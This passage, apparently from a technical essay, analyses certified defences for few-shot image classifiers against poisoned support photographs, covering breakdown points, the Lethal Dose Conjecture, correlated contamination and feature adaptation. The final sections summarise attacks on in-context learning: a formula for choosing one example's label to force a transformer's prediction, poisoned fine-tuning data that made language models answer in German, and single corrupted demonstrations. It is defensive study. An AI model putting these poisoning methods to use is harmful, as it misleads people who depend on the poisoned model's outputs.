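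The one-half ceiling still holds, because its proof assumes an attacker who can move half the sample arbitrarily far. Here, altering all ten photographs would raise the average of the remaining distances by at most 0.08. Even an ordinary mean is safe against such an attacker. Altering seven of the ten photographs raises the mean distance by at most 0.056, but can raise the average of the two middle distances by up to 0.08. Lai and colleagues compare their 48% with zero for FCert and the voting methods, but those zeros are for an attacker who can replace photographs with anything.

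The noise makes the images harder to recognise. LeFCert-L feeds the noisy copies directly to the encoder, while LeFCert-LD first cleans them with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

| Dataset | Variant | T = 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
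| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-L | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert-L | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert-LD | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Denoising restores most of the lost accuracy on the two datasets with larger images but lowers it further on CIFAR-FS. At T = 3, plain LeFCert certifies more images than either variant on all three datasets, and its guarantee covers arbitrary replacement, which includes small pixel changes. The variants are therefore useful only to someone who expects five or more altered images and is sure that none of them has changed noticeably. They are also slow: on tieredImageNet, LeFCert-LD took about an hour to process ten support sets, while LeFCert took five and a half seconds.

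### The missing confidence level

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Lai and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. As with bagging, the certificate then holds only with some probability. Their appendix gives the correction, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality: with probability 1 − α, the measured distance is within

2 · √( ln(2/α) / 2000 )

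of its expected value. They do not state α, and the algorithm they print adds only the 0.08. At α = 0.05 the correction would be 0.086, more than the attacker's entire influence, and at α = 0.001 it would be 0.12.

The actual errors are probably smaller, since the root-mean-square error of an average of 1,000 unit vectors is at most 0.032. But a certificate cannot rely on the typical error, and a 5-way 10-shot task involves 50 support photographs and a test photograph, any of which could have an unusually large error. The 48% is best treated as an estimate with no stated confidence level. The figures for FCert and plain LeFCert don't need a confidence level because they involve no sampling.

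Pautov and colleagues found that noise left over in the averaged features tends to push them away from any fixed point, so the expected value of the measured distance is larger than the true distance. A confidence interval around the measured distance therefore estimates that larger value instead of the true distance. To avoid this, they form two averages from separate noise samples, subtract the class mean from each and take the dot product of the two differences, whose expected value is exactly the squared true distance. They set α to 0.001 and allowed up to 500,000 noisy copies per image.

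*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to newer CLIP classifiers. On an ImageNet task, accuracy is 95.9% on clean images, and certified accuracy is 50.0% at the largest perturbation reported. Like the method of Pautov and colleagues, it protects against changes to the test image and assumes that the training data is unaltered.

### When only the labels can change

Another weaker attacker can change labels but not photographs. The features are then trustworthy, and the defender can divide the data into parts without looking at the labels, so flipping a label never moves a sample to another part. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use this to drop the assumption that a single bad sample always changes a part's vote. For each part, they calculate how many flips it takes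 to change the vote to each other class. They then search for the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips, which is a form of the knapsack problem and quick to solve.

The count for each part is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, because these behave like simpler models called kernel methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than using 1,000 parts with the older vote count. This could help few-shot users, since fifty photographs do not divide into many useful parts. However, the certificate does not protect against a colliding photograph with a correct label.

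### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The measurements do not show whether a cleverer defence could do much better against arbitrary replacement. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if an accurate prediction needs at least n clean samples, no defence with N samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner finds the correct label with at least a chosen probability τ. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every N, some attack changes at most a constant times N/n samples on average and reduces the chance of the correct label to 1/C, the level of guessing. The attack may add and remove samples, so a replacement counts as two changes. A difficult photograph has a larger n than an easy one, so its limit is lower.

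The reason is that when two distributions are hard to tell apart, a learner needs many samples to distinguish them and an attacker needs to change only a few. Suppose the test input should be called a stoat if the data come from a distribution U and a weasel if they come from V. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to the same event, so that a small δ means they are hard to tell apart. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove that a learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean samples to distinguish U from V, and that an attacker can make N samples from U look exactly like samples from V by changing an average of δN of them.

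They prove the conjecture for several kinds of task. In one, a perfect encoder groups the inputs by class, and the learner only has to match each group to its label. This takes n samples, where n is on the order of C. A C-way K-shot support set has N = CK samples, so N/n is on the order of K. With perfect features, the tolerance is therefore proportional to the number of photographs per class, as it is for FCert. The conjecture leaves constants unspecified, so it does not determine whether the limit for ten photographs is four or five.

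In another model, each class is a normal distribution of feature vectors with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Accurate prediction then takes on the order of C/Δ samples, and the tolerance is on the order of ΔK. Δ depends on how much nearer the test input is to its own class centre than to the next nearest centre. It is about 0.38 if the difference is one standard deviation and 0.95 if it is four, and it never exceeds 1. Better features can therefore raise the tolerance substantially when the classes overlap, but only up to a fixed multiple of K. This agrees with the results of the second protocol, in which FCert tolerates far fewer replacements on CiteSeer than on tieredImageNet and every method reaches zero at the same point.

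If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already optimal up to a constant, because it can train N/n classifiers on n samples each. Improving it then means finding learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by changing only how they augmented the training images. On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers reached the same accuracy with half as much data, and the certified tolerance roughly doubled. On a traffic-sign dataset, they needed a quarter to a third as much, and the tolerance more than tripled. The near tie between FCert and partition voting in the first table also suggests that the features matter more than the method of combining them.

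The conjecture does not cover LeFCert. In the perfect-encoder case, the proof considers only learners that treat labels as arbitrary symbols, meaning that swapping "stoat" and "weasel" throughout the training data also swaps them in the predictions. LeFCert does not behave this way because it uses the meanings of the class names, which CLIP learned from training data that this attacker cannot reach.

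### What theorists have proved

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for error averaged over test inputs in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. Suppose some rule in a known class labels everything correctly, and an attacker who knows the test input replaces a share η of the training data. The best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. To keep the error below e, the attacker's share must stay below about e/d. Learning to the same accuracy from clean data takes roughly n = d/e samples, so the number of poisoned samples that can be tolerated among N is again about N/n.

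If no rule is perfect, some labels are unpredictable, and an attacker can exploit a deterministic learner. Suppose the clean labels for a blurred photograph are as random as coin tosses, and the learner predicts the majority of 100 such labels. An attacker who changes ten of them can choose the majority in about 95% of cases, and so make the prediction wrong whichever label is correct. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner avoids this. It chooses a rule at random, strongly favouring rules with few mistakes, so a small change in the data changes the probabilities only slightly. Its error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in general. This holds even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance. Since clean learning to within e of the best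 rule takes about d/e² samples here, the tolerance is again about N/n.

These theorems are of little direct use to the warden. Linear rules on 512 features have a VC dimension of 513, so with one bad photograph in ten the product dη is about 51, far above the largest possible error of 1. A useful bound would have to account for how well the encoder has already arranged the photographs, as Wang, Levine and Feizi do with their clouds.

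The limit also concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may overestimate how much an attacker can lower overall accuracy, since the bad samples that change one input's label may not change another's. Both n and the VC results also depend on the assumption that the clean samples are independent draws from one distribution, which FCert's proof does not require.

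## Which claims need independent observations

FCert's certificate guarantees that, for one finite support set, no replacement of T samples changes the label of a given test photograph, wherever the samples came from. Users often want a different assurance, such as "this classifier is safe when 10% of the available photographs are poisoned". Whether that is true depends on how many poisoned photographs end up in the support set, which in turn depends on how they get there.

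### Malicious and stochastic breakdown

Statisticians call breakdown malicious when an adversary chooses which observations to corrupt, and stochastic when observations are corrupted at random. The replacement breakdown point describes the malicious case. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010), in *Yet another breakdown point notion*, call it "deliberately probability-free".

The breakdown point can be much lower when an adversary places the bad samples than when they land at random, if the data have a structure the adversary can exploit. In the 5-way 10-shot tasks of Lai and colleagues, FCert certified no predictions against five replacements, because an attacker can put all five bad photographs in one class. If the five landed at random among the 50, the chance of all five falling in one class would be 5 × C(10,5)/C(50,5), or about 0.06%.

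Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, gives a regression example with the same structure. An experimenter takes m measurements at each of p + 1 points, just enough to determine the fit. Corrupting half the measurements at one point is enough to break the fit, so the breakdown point is at most about 1/(2(p+1)), no matter how large m is. For a few-shot classifier with C classes, the corresponding share is about 1/(2C) of the support set.

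Some theorems allow an adversary but still assume that the clean data are random. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) proves that minimising the hinge loss, as support vector machines do, tolerates a constant share of outliers if the classes are well separated. The outliers are arbitrary under "malicious noise", and under "nasty noise" they may also depend on the clean samples drawn. But the theorem assumes that the clean samples are random draws, and it requires more of them as the number of features grows. It needs these assumptions because its conclusion is about accuracy on new inputs, whereas FCert's proof can do without them because it shows only that one label stays the same.

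### The same certificate with different risks

Suppose that each of the warden's five stoat photographs is bad with probability 10%, independently of the others. An attacker controls the median distance once three are bad, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. Now suppose that all five come from one website, and that everything on the site is bad with probability 10%. The chance that the attacker controls the median is then 10%, almost twelve times as high. Each photograph on its own is as likely to be bad as before. If the photographs are the same, so are their distances, and FCert computes the same certificate in both cases.

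The gap widens with more photographs. The table assumes maximum trimming and a 10% chance that any given photograph is bad.

| Photographs in the class | Bad ones needed to control the score | Independent photographs | One website | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 8 | 0.003% | 10% | 18.8% |

The figures in the last column hold however the photographs depend on one another. Five photographs contain 0.5 bad ones on average. If three or more are bad with probability P, the average is at least 3P, so P cannot exceed 1/6. An attacker reaches this limit by corrupting three random photographs in only one support set out of six. With maximum trimming, the risk for one class never exceeds twice the chance that a single photograph is bad. A warden who knows nothing about dependence can rely on this bound, but collecting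 more photographs does not lower it.

Even occasional dependence can account for most of the risk. If a fifth of support sets each take all their photographs from a single website and the rest are independent, the risk for five photographs is 2.7%, and three quarters of that comes from the single-site sets.

A certificate and a model of how bad photographs arrive together bound the risk for one test photograph. If the clean support set has a certified size of r and B is the number of bad samples, then

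P(the label changes) ≤ P(B > r).

If a test photograph has a certified size of 2 under a Group Attack and the ten support photographs are independent, the chance that more than two are bad is 7.0%. If the certified size is instead 2 per class under an Individual Attack, the label can change only if one class contains at least three bad photographs, which has a 1.7% chance. The per-class certificate is therefore much more valuable against random contamination, but if all ten photographs come from one website, the bound is 10% with either certificate.

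Huber complained that statisticians paid too little attention to how sample size affects such calculations. If 1% of photographs are bad and the draws are independent, a sample of 10 contains no bad photographs about 90% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 contains about ten on average. He considered the breakdown point most useful in small samples. In a large sample with heavy contamination, there may be enough data to model the bad data instead.

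The warden can also create independence by choosing photographs at random. Suppose an online collection holds 1,000 stoat photographs and an attacker has poisoned 100 of them. If the warden draws five at random, the chance that three or more are poisoned is 0.84%, no matter which 100 the attacker chose or how many of them are near-copies. If the warden takes the first five search results, the attacker can try to get three poisoned photographs to the top of the list, and the 10% rate is little help in estimating the risk. Random selection doesn't help, though, if the attacker may control the whole collection.

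### The breakdown point as an exponent

Independence also gives the breakdown point a second meaning. He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and their Breakdown Points*, compared the chance that an estimate is off by more than a with the chance that a single observation is. They used the ratio

B(a) = log P(|T − θ| > a) / log P(one observation exceeds θ by more than a),

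where θ is the true centre. If B is 3, the estimate's chance of a large error shrinks roughly like the cube of one observation's chance.

The theorem applies to translation-equivariant estimators that never decrease when an observation increases, and it assumes independent draws from a continuous, symmetric distribution. If m* is the smallest number of replacements that breaks the estimator, B stays between m* and n − m* + 1 as a grows. With five observations, the bounds give B = 3 for the median, 2 to 4 for a trimmed mean with K′ = 1, and 1 to 5 for the mean. The mean reaches 5 if the data are normal but only 1 if their tails are heavy, so an estimator with a high breakdown point gives up some protection when large errors are rare.

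The median of five distances can exceed a threshold only if at least three of them do, and if the distances are independent, we can multiply their probabilities. If each clean distance then exceeds some large value with probability 1%, the median exceeds it about once in 100,000 cases. If the five photographs are instead crops of one image with nearly equal distances, they all exceed it together, so the median also exceeds it 1% of the time. The exponent on the probability drops from 3 to 1, although the median still tolerates two replacements.

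### Averages need a model too

Someone choosing a classifier before collecting any photographs needs to know what certified size to expect on average. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko faced the same problem with estimates of a bank's operational losses, where the finite-sample breakdown point varied strongly from sample to sample and could even be zero. They considered this dependence on the sample desirable for checking whether a procedure is safe on actual data, but unhelpful for ranking procedures beforehand, so they averaged the breakdown point over samples from an ideal model. A particular sample may have much less protection than this average.

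Published certified accuracy is a similar average, and its margin of error also depends on independence. In the first protocol of Lai and colleagues, FCert certified 72% of 50 CIFAR-FS images against three replacements. If the 50 results were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. But each group of five test images shared a support set. If those five always passed or failed together, there would be only ten independent results, and the standard error would be 14 points. The true standard error is probably between these figures. The certificates for the 50 images are valid in either case, and the only uncertainty is whether the next image would be certified.

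### When one bad observation spoils several values

Geostatisticians have long worked with observations that depend on each other. They use a variogram, which describes how much measurements at two places tend to differ depending on the distance between them. To estimate it at a distance h, they take the differences between all pairs of measurements h apart and compute the spread of those differences.

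One bad measurement spoils every difference it enters. Genton (1998), in *Spatial Breakdown Point of Variogram Estimators*, counted up to two spoiled differences per bad measurement on a line and up to four on a grid. An estimator of spread that tolerates almost half of the differences being bad therefore tolerates a much smaller share of bad measurements. On a 10 × 10 grid with the bad measurements in the worst positions, that share was between 8% and 25%, depending on h, the distance between the paired measurements.

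The same estimator tolerates about 30% bad measurements when they are placed at random. If a share q of the measurements is bad, a difference is clean only if both measurements in it are clean, which happens with probability of about (1 − q)². Half of the differences are spoiled when (1 − q)² = 1/2, or q ≈ 29%. In Genton's simulations, 25 bad measurements out of 100 spoiled an average of 44% of the differences, close to the 43.75% given by the formula. The share varied between runs and reached 50% at the largest distance in one of them.

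The same would happen to a classifier that used the distances between support photographs, perhaps to measure how spread out a class is. Five photographs form ten pairs, which give ten distances. One bad photograph spoils four of the distances and two spoil seven. The median of the ten distances therefore tolerates only one bad photograph, while the median of the five distances to a test photograph tolerates two.

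Bad measurements may also arrive in blocks. In *Nonparametric directional variogram estimation in the presence of outlier blocks*, Gierse and Fried (2024) considered satellite images, where a cloud ruins many neighbouring pixels at once. In their simulations, Genton's variogram estimator worked well with isolated outliers, but blocks affected it strongly. Their alternative combines neighbouring pixels into vectors, finds the most compact subset containing just over half of the vectors, and estimates the variogram from that subset. It did better than the established estimators when outliers came in blocks.

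In one of their settings, the estimator can withstand a cloud of 25 bad pixels but is vulnerable to eight well-placed ones. The setting has 15 rows of 15 pixels and uses vectors of eight neighbouring pixels in a row, which gives eight overlapping vectors per row and 120 in all. A cloud of 5 × 5 pixels touches five rows and spoils at most 40 vectors, a third of the total. But the middle pixel of a row belongs to all eight of that row's vectors, so eight bad pixels, each in the middle of a different row, spoil 64 vectors, more than half.

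In a time series, the arrangement of the outliers can even determine where the estimate ends up. In the example of Genton and Lucas, where each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, a single huge outlier drives the least-squares estimate to 0. That estimate is

θ̂ = Σ xₜxₜ₋₁ / Σ xₜ₋₁².

In the lag-1 autocorrelation estimate, a single outlier of size A adds a multiple of A to the numerator and A² to the denominator, so a large outlier pulls the estimate toward 0 and makes the series look like pure noise. A run of k equal outliers adds about (k − 1)A² to the numerator and kA² to the denominator, which moves the estimate toward (k − 1)/k. Ten large outliers in a row therefore make the series look strongly dependent, with an estimate near 0.9.

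Genton and Lucas (2003) argue in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* that earlier definitions typically fail for dependent data. Those definitions specify in advance which values count as breakdown, while theirs depends on whether the good data still affect the result. If the warden's single website is bad, no good stoat photographs are left to influence the label, so the classifier has clearly broken down by this criterion.

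### General theorems for dependent data

Hampel's theory includes qualitative robustness, a weaker property than a breakdown point. An estimator has it if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. Hampel assumed independent observations, and later authors relaxed this assumption.

*Robustness of Estimators on Stationary Observations* (Papantoni-Kazakos and Gray, 1979) extended the theory to stationary ergodic processes, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time and whose long-run averages converge. It replaced Hampel's distance between the distributions of single observations with a distance between whole processes. This change is essential because each photograph in a set of five can have the same distribution whether the five are independent or copies of one photograph.

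In *Qualitative Robustness for Stochastic Processes*, Boente, Fraiman and Yohai (1987) went beyond identically distributed observations and measured distances between samples. They also defined strong and weak forms of resistance, which formalize the idea that a small change in the sample should cause only a small change in the estimate. The two forms are equivalent for independent, identically distributed data, but for other data they proved only that the weak form is equivalent to their version of qualitative robustness. Some estimators for autoregressions are strongly resistant, including common ones that limit the influence of extreme values on both sides of the equation.

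Zähle (2012), in *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing*, showed that Hampel's main theorem still holds for a notion of robustness that allows dependent observations, provided the observed frequencies approach the true ones as the sample grows. Zähle studies this under strong mixing, where the dependence between distant observations fades. The single website does not fit this setting, because the share of bad photographs is either 0 or 100% however many the warden takes from the site, and never approaches 10%.

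None of these theorems shows how many bad photographs a class of five can tolerate. They show which estimators change gradually under small disturbances, mostly in large samples, whereas the warden is worried about a large disturbance in a small sample.

### Counting contributors instead of photographs

If one contributor supplied three of the five stoat photographs, that contributor could, if malicious, move the median arbitrarily far. The warden may therefore find it more useful to know how many malicious contributors the classifier tolerates than how many poisoned photographs.

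The closest precedent is *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014), which splits a data set among k machines, runs a robust algorithm on each, and combines the k results. If the algorithm on each machine tolerates a share λ* of outliers, averaging the results lets an attacker succeed with only λ*/k of the data, by putting all the outliers on one machine. Combining the results robustly raises the worst case to λ*/2, because the attacker must then exceed λ* on half of the machines. The tolerance is λ* if the outliers are spread evenly, and it approaches 1/2 + λ*/2 if they completely fill almost half of the machines. With λ* = 1/2, the tolerance therefore ranges from a quarter to three quarters of the data, depending only on where the outliers are.

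The warden can treat each contributor like a machine, averaging the distances from the test photograph to that contributor's stoat photographs and then taking the median of the contributors' averages. FCert's proof carries over if the number of contributors per class is fixed, because one bad contributor changes only one average. The sliding window then runs over contributors.

The next table compares the two medians. Each contributor is bad with probability 10%, independently of the others, and a bad contributor's photographs are all bad.

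| Photographs from each contributor | Median over photographs: bad contributors tolerated | Chance of failure | Median over contributors: bad contributors tolerated | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.86% | 2 | 0.86% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 5.2% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 2.8% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 2.8% |
| 4, 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 19% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

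Taking the median over contributors instead of photographs helps only when one contributor supplied most of the photographs and at least two others supplied the rest. With two contributors, the median is the mean of two numbers, and either contributor can ruin it. The median over contributors can also do worse than the median over photographs when contributors are honest but some photographs are bad. If three contributors supplied 3, 1 and 1 photographs, bad photographs from the two smaller contributors would control the median over contributors but not the median over photographs.

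The warden can also keep FCert unchanged and restate its certificate in terms of contributors. If a label has a certified size of r under a Group Attack, no group of contributors who together supplied at most r of the photographs can change it. For example, a label with a certified size of 2 is safe from one contributor who supplied two photographs or from two contributors who supplied one each.

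Crops and near-duplicates need the same treatment. Suppose the warden makes four crops of each of the five stoat photographs and uses all 25 images. The median of 25 distances tolerates 12 replacements, but every crop of a bad original is also bad, so three bad originals produce 15 bad images and control the median. The tolerance is still two originals out of five. The chance of failure is 0.86%, but treating the 25 images as independent would put it at about one in six million.

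Near-duplicates can also make a certificate look reassuring. Five frames from one burst of a camera trap are almost the same distance from a test photograph. If they are all closer to it than any weasel photograph is, FCert certifies two replacements per class, the most it can with five photographs. The certificate is correct, but all five labels depend on one decision about what the animal was, so a single mistake would make them all wrong.

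### When contributors are hard to identify

However, the warden may not know who the contributors are. One person can open five accounts, or five websites can copy the same photograph. The expired-domain attack that Han and colleagues cite makes this worse, because a single buyer can take over sites that used to have different owners.

Wrongly splitting one contributor into two groups is more harmful than wrongly merging two contributors into one. If the warden merges two contributors, T bad contributors still corrupt at most T groups, so a certificate for T groups remains valid, although having fewer groups reduces the tolerance. A bad contributor split across two groups can corrupt both, and a certificate for one group does not cover that attack. The warden should therefore merge when in doubt. Photographs that are near-copies, share an uploader or come from the same website can go into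 one group without proof of a common origin.

Limiting how many photographs each contributor can supply to a class can replace a full list of identities. If no contributor supplied more than b photographs to a class, then T bad contributors supplied at most bT of them. With fifteen photographs per class, the median tolerates seven replacements, so with a limit of three photographs per contributor it tolerates two bad contributors. The warden still has to enforce the limit, which is hard if accounts are free.

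Tracing the origin of millions of web images is impractical, but a few-shot user like the warden has only ten photographs and can ask where each one came from. Five stoat photographs taken by five colleagues on different days justify the 0.86% much better than five search results do. If the warden cannot rule out that one person uploaded all five, the cautious count is one contributor, which makes the tolerance zero, even though the certificate for two replaced photographs is still correct.

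## When the support set changes the features

FCert's proof needs each distance to depend on only one support photograph. The warden can guarantee this by choosing the encoder, the distance and the trimming level K′ before looking at any support photographs. Many users of pretrained models instead adjust the model to their examples, so one bad example can affect how the model represents all the others.

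### What has to be fixed

An estimator is fixed if someone chooses the rule for turning data into an answer before seeing the data. Even a complicated rule such as "train the encoder on the support set for 100 steps from these starting values, then pick the nearest class mean" is fixed, because the same ten photographs always give the same classifier. It therefore has a breakdown point, and each of its predictions has a resistance, even if nobody can calculate them.

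FCert needs something stronger. With a frozen encoder g, the distance from the test photograph u to the support photograph xᵢ is

dᵢ = ‖g(u) − g(xᵢ)‖,

and replacing x₁ changes only d₁. If the user trains the encoder on the support set D, the distance becomes

dᵢ = ‖g(u; D) − g(xᵢ; D)‖.

D now appears in every distance, so replacing x₁ can change all K distances in its class and every distance in the other classes. The certificate relies on all but T of the clean distances staying unchanged under attack, but here the attack may change all of them.

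### One bad photograph, ten new distances

The support set can change the features without any training. Suppose the warden subtracts the mean of the support set from every feature vector and then rescales each vector to length 1. Suppose also that the encoder produces only two features, with all five stoats at (2, 0), all five weasels at (−2, 0) and the test photograph at (1, 1). The attacker replaces one weasel photograph with an image at (38, 20).

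| | Clean set | One weasel replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the support set | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Test photograph minus the mean | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Each stoat minus the mean | (2, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| Each genuine weasel minus the mean | (−2, 0) | (−6, −2) |
| Distance to each stoat after rescaling | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Distance to each genuine weasel after rescaling | 1.85 | 0 |
| Label from the median distances | stoat | weasel |

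The bad image ends up 1.99 from the test photograph, so trimming discards it, but it has already changed the features of the other nine images by shifting the mean. After the new mean is subtracted, the test photograph and the genuine weasels lie in exactly the same direction. Applying FCert's formulas to the clean distances in the table would give a certified size of two per class, although the classifier cannot tolerate even one poisoned image. If the features are rescaled but not centred, the stoats are 0.77 from the test photograph and the genuine weasels 1.85, both before and after the attack, and the label stays the same.

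If the encoder's vectors already have length 1, replacing one of ten can move their mean by at most 0.2. This weakens the attack, but every distance can still change. The warden can avoid the problem with little extra work by subtracting a mean computed in advance from other photographs.

### Which practices keep the premise

| Practice | What one bad photograph can change | Does FCert's bound apply? |
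|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, K′ set in advance | One distance | Yes |
| Linear probe on frozen features | All the weights, but no other photograph's features | No |
| Prompts learned from the support set | The vectors of all the class names | No |
| Adapter trained on the support set | All the features that pass through it | No |
| Full fine-tuning | All the features | No |
| K′ chosen on the support set | One distance and the amount of trimming | Only if it holds for every candidate K′ |

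A linear probe does not change the features, but it has no distances to trim, so it needs a different proof. Prompt learning replaces a phrase such as "A photo of a" with vectors that an optimiser fits to the support set. This would undermine LeFCert, which relies on class names that an attacker cannot influence. An adapter is a small trainable layer on top of a frozen encoder. Every photograph passes through it, so having fewer parameters does not make an adapter safer in this respect.

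The choice of K′ is easy to overlook, but it can change the label. Suppose the stoat distances are 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, and the weasel distances are 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.80 and 0.90. With K′ = 1 the scores are 0.37 and 0.58, so the label is stoat, and FCert certifies it against any one replacement. With K′ = 2 the scores are the medians, 0.50 and 0.49, so the label is weasel. If the warden picks whichever K′ classifies the support photographs best, an attacker can change the label just by changing which K′ is picked. One replaced photograph could do this without changing any of these ten distances. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting K′ beforehand. A warden who wants to compare several values can compute a certificate for each and report the smallest, provided they all give the same label.

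### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Wang and colleagues also compared FCert with full fine-tuning, which trains the encoder together with a linear layer. The tasks were 5-way 5-shot, with CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders and the same number of poisoned samples in every class. Under attack, full fine-tuning was generally about as accurate as a linear probe, and FCert was more accurate than both. Full fine-tuning did badly in some settings, which the team attributes to the encoder overfitting to so few support samples. So with five photographs per class, the warden has little reason to give up the certificate for fine-tuning.

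More data makes fine-tuning more attractive, but the share of bad examples becomes a poor guide to the damage. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments that use poisoned examples to make a language model answer Michael in German. When the entire training set was 15,000 poisoned examples, the model Gemma-3-4b-it never learned to do this, however long the training lasted. With 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones, it answered in German 92% of the time in a single run. Another model, Qwen3-8B, learned the behavior from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones but not from 400. The minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples are in each training batch. Controlling more of the data can never hurt an attacker who is free to choose what to do with it, but a particular kind of poison can evidently work better when mixed with clean examples.

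We can sometimes calculate the breakdown point of a whole training procedure. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) defines it in terms of the network's predictions, because different weights can produce the same predictions. Training by least squares or maximum likelihood has a breakdown point of zero, while training with a more robust loss has a high one. The theorem applies to regression with large samples, so the warden cannot use it to work out how many of ten photographs can be bad before a label changes.

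### A rule that nobody wrote down

For in-context learning, the user gives a model labelled examples followed by a test input, and the model predicts the test input's label in a single pass. The model's parameters stay frozen, but its features can change with the examples because it processes them together with the test input. The rule it uses to predict a label from the examples is a by-product of pretraining.

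Alparslan measured what one mislabelled copy of a test row does inside the two tabular models. TabPFN's decision is a weighted vote over the labelled rows. In the predictions that one copy flipped, the copy received only 31% of the weight on average, too little to win alone, but the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class rose from 11% to 45%. If the other rows had shared the remaining 69% in their old proportions, the wrong class would have had about 39%, including the copy's share, and lost. So the copy flipped these predictions mostly by changing how much the genuine rows counted, which FCert's proof assumes cannot happen.

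In TabICL, the attack moved the test row's feature vector. Before the attack, about one of the row's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. After one poisoned copy was added, about 21 of the 25 did when the prediction flipped. The class means hardly changed direction, so a defence that monitored only them would have missed the attack.

Sometimes a learned rule turns out to be a familiar one. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes a network trained to estimate a mean from a sample. When a share p of n observations equals −100, theory predicts an average estimate of

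−100 · p · n/(n + 1),

or about −9.1 for one bad observation in ten. The network's estimates matched the theory closely. It had learned to average, and an average tolerates no replacements.

### One example can be enough

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved a similar result for in-context regression. They studied a simplified transformer with one layer and linear attention. After pretraining on linear regression tasks, its prediction from M examples has the form

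ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ · xᵢᵀAu,

where the xᵢ are feature vectors, the yᵢ are their numerical labels and pretraining determines the matrix A. An attacker who wants the prediction to be b can replace the first example's label with

y₁ = (M·b − Σᵢ₌₂ yᵢ · xᵢᵀAu) / (x₁ᵀAu),

where the sum runs over the other examples. This works unless x₁ᵀAu is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random features. The attacker can also choose any nonzero label and adjust the features instead, so either the features or the label can look ordinary. One replacement out of M therefore controls the output completely, however large M is.

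The team then attacked standard transformers with eight layers, each given 40 examples with 20 features. Changing the features of one example was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels alone generally had to change several examples. Longer contexts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but made little difference against a fixed proportion, much as a larger sample would for a median.

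Training on attacked examples made the models considerably more robust. In several cases, training against three altered examples also helped against seven. Clean accuracy fell only a little when training against feature attacks and moderately when training against label attacks. The gain in robustness is empirical, though, so a stronger attack might undo it. The experiments suggest that a tolerance measured on one model may not carry over to another. Attacks designed for one large transformer often failed on others with the same architecture and training recipe but a different random seed, so the models may have learned different rules.

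*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proves that the disturbance a linear transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of its attention heads' dimension. But that disturbance is a limited shift in the distribution of tasks, whereas Anwar and colleagues let the attacker move one example as far as necessary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a larger model is safer against their attack.

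### Language models and prior knowledge

Language models can also follow a single bad example over many correct ones. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models tasks they could not solve without examples, such as working out an unknown arithmetic operation. One corrupted example cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. When corruption turned one of Qwen3-4B's right answers into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

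The damage also depended on the bad example's position in the prompt. FCert sorts its distances, so the order of the photographs doesn't matter, but a certificate for a prompt would have to cover every position the attacker can reach. Switching off a few of the model's attention heads improved performance by more than 10%, but this also came without a guarantee.

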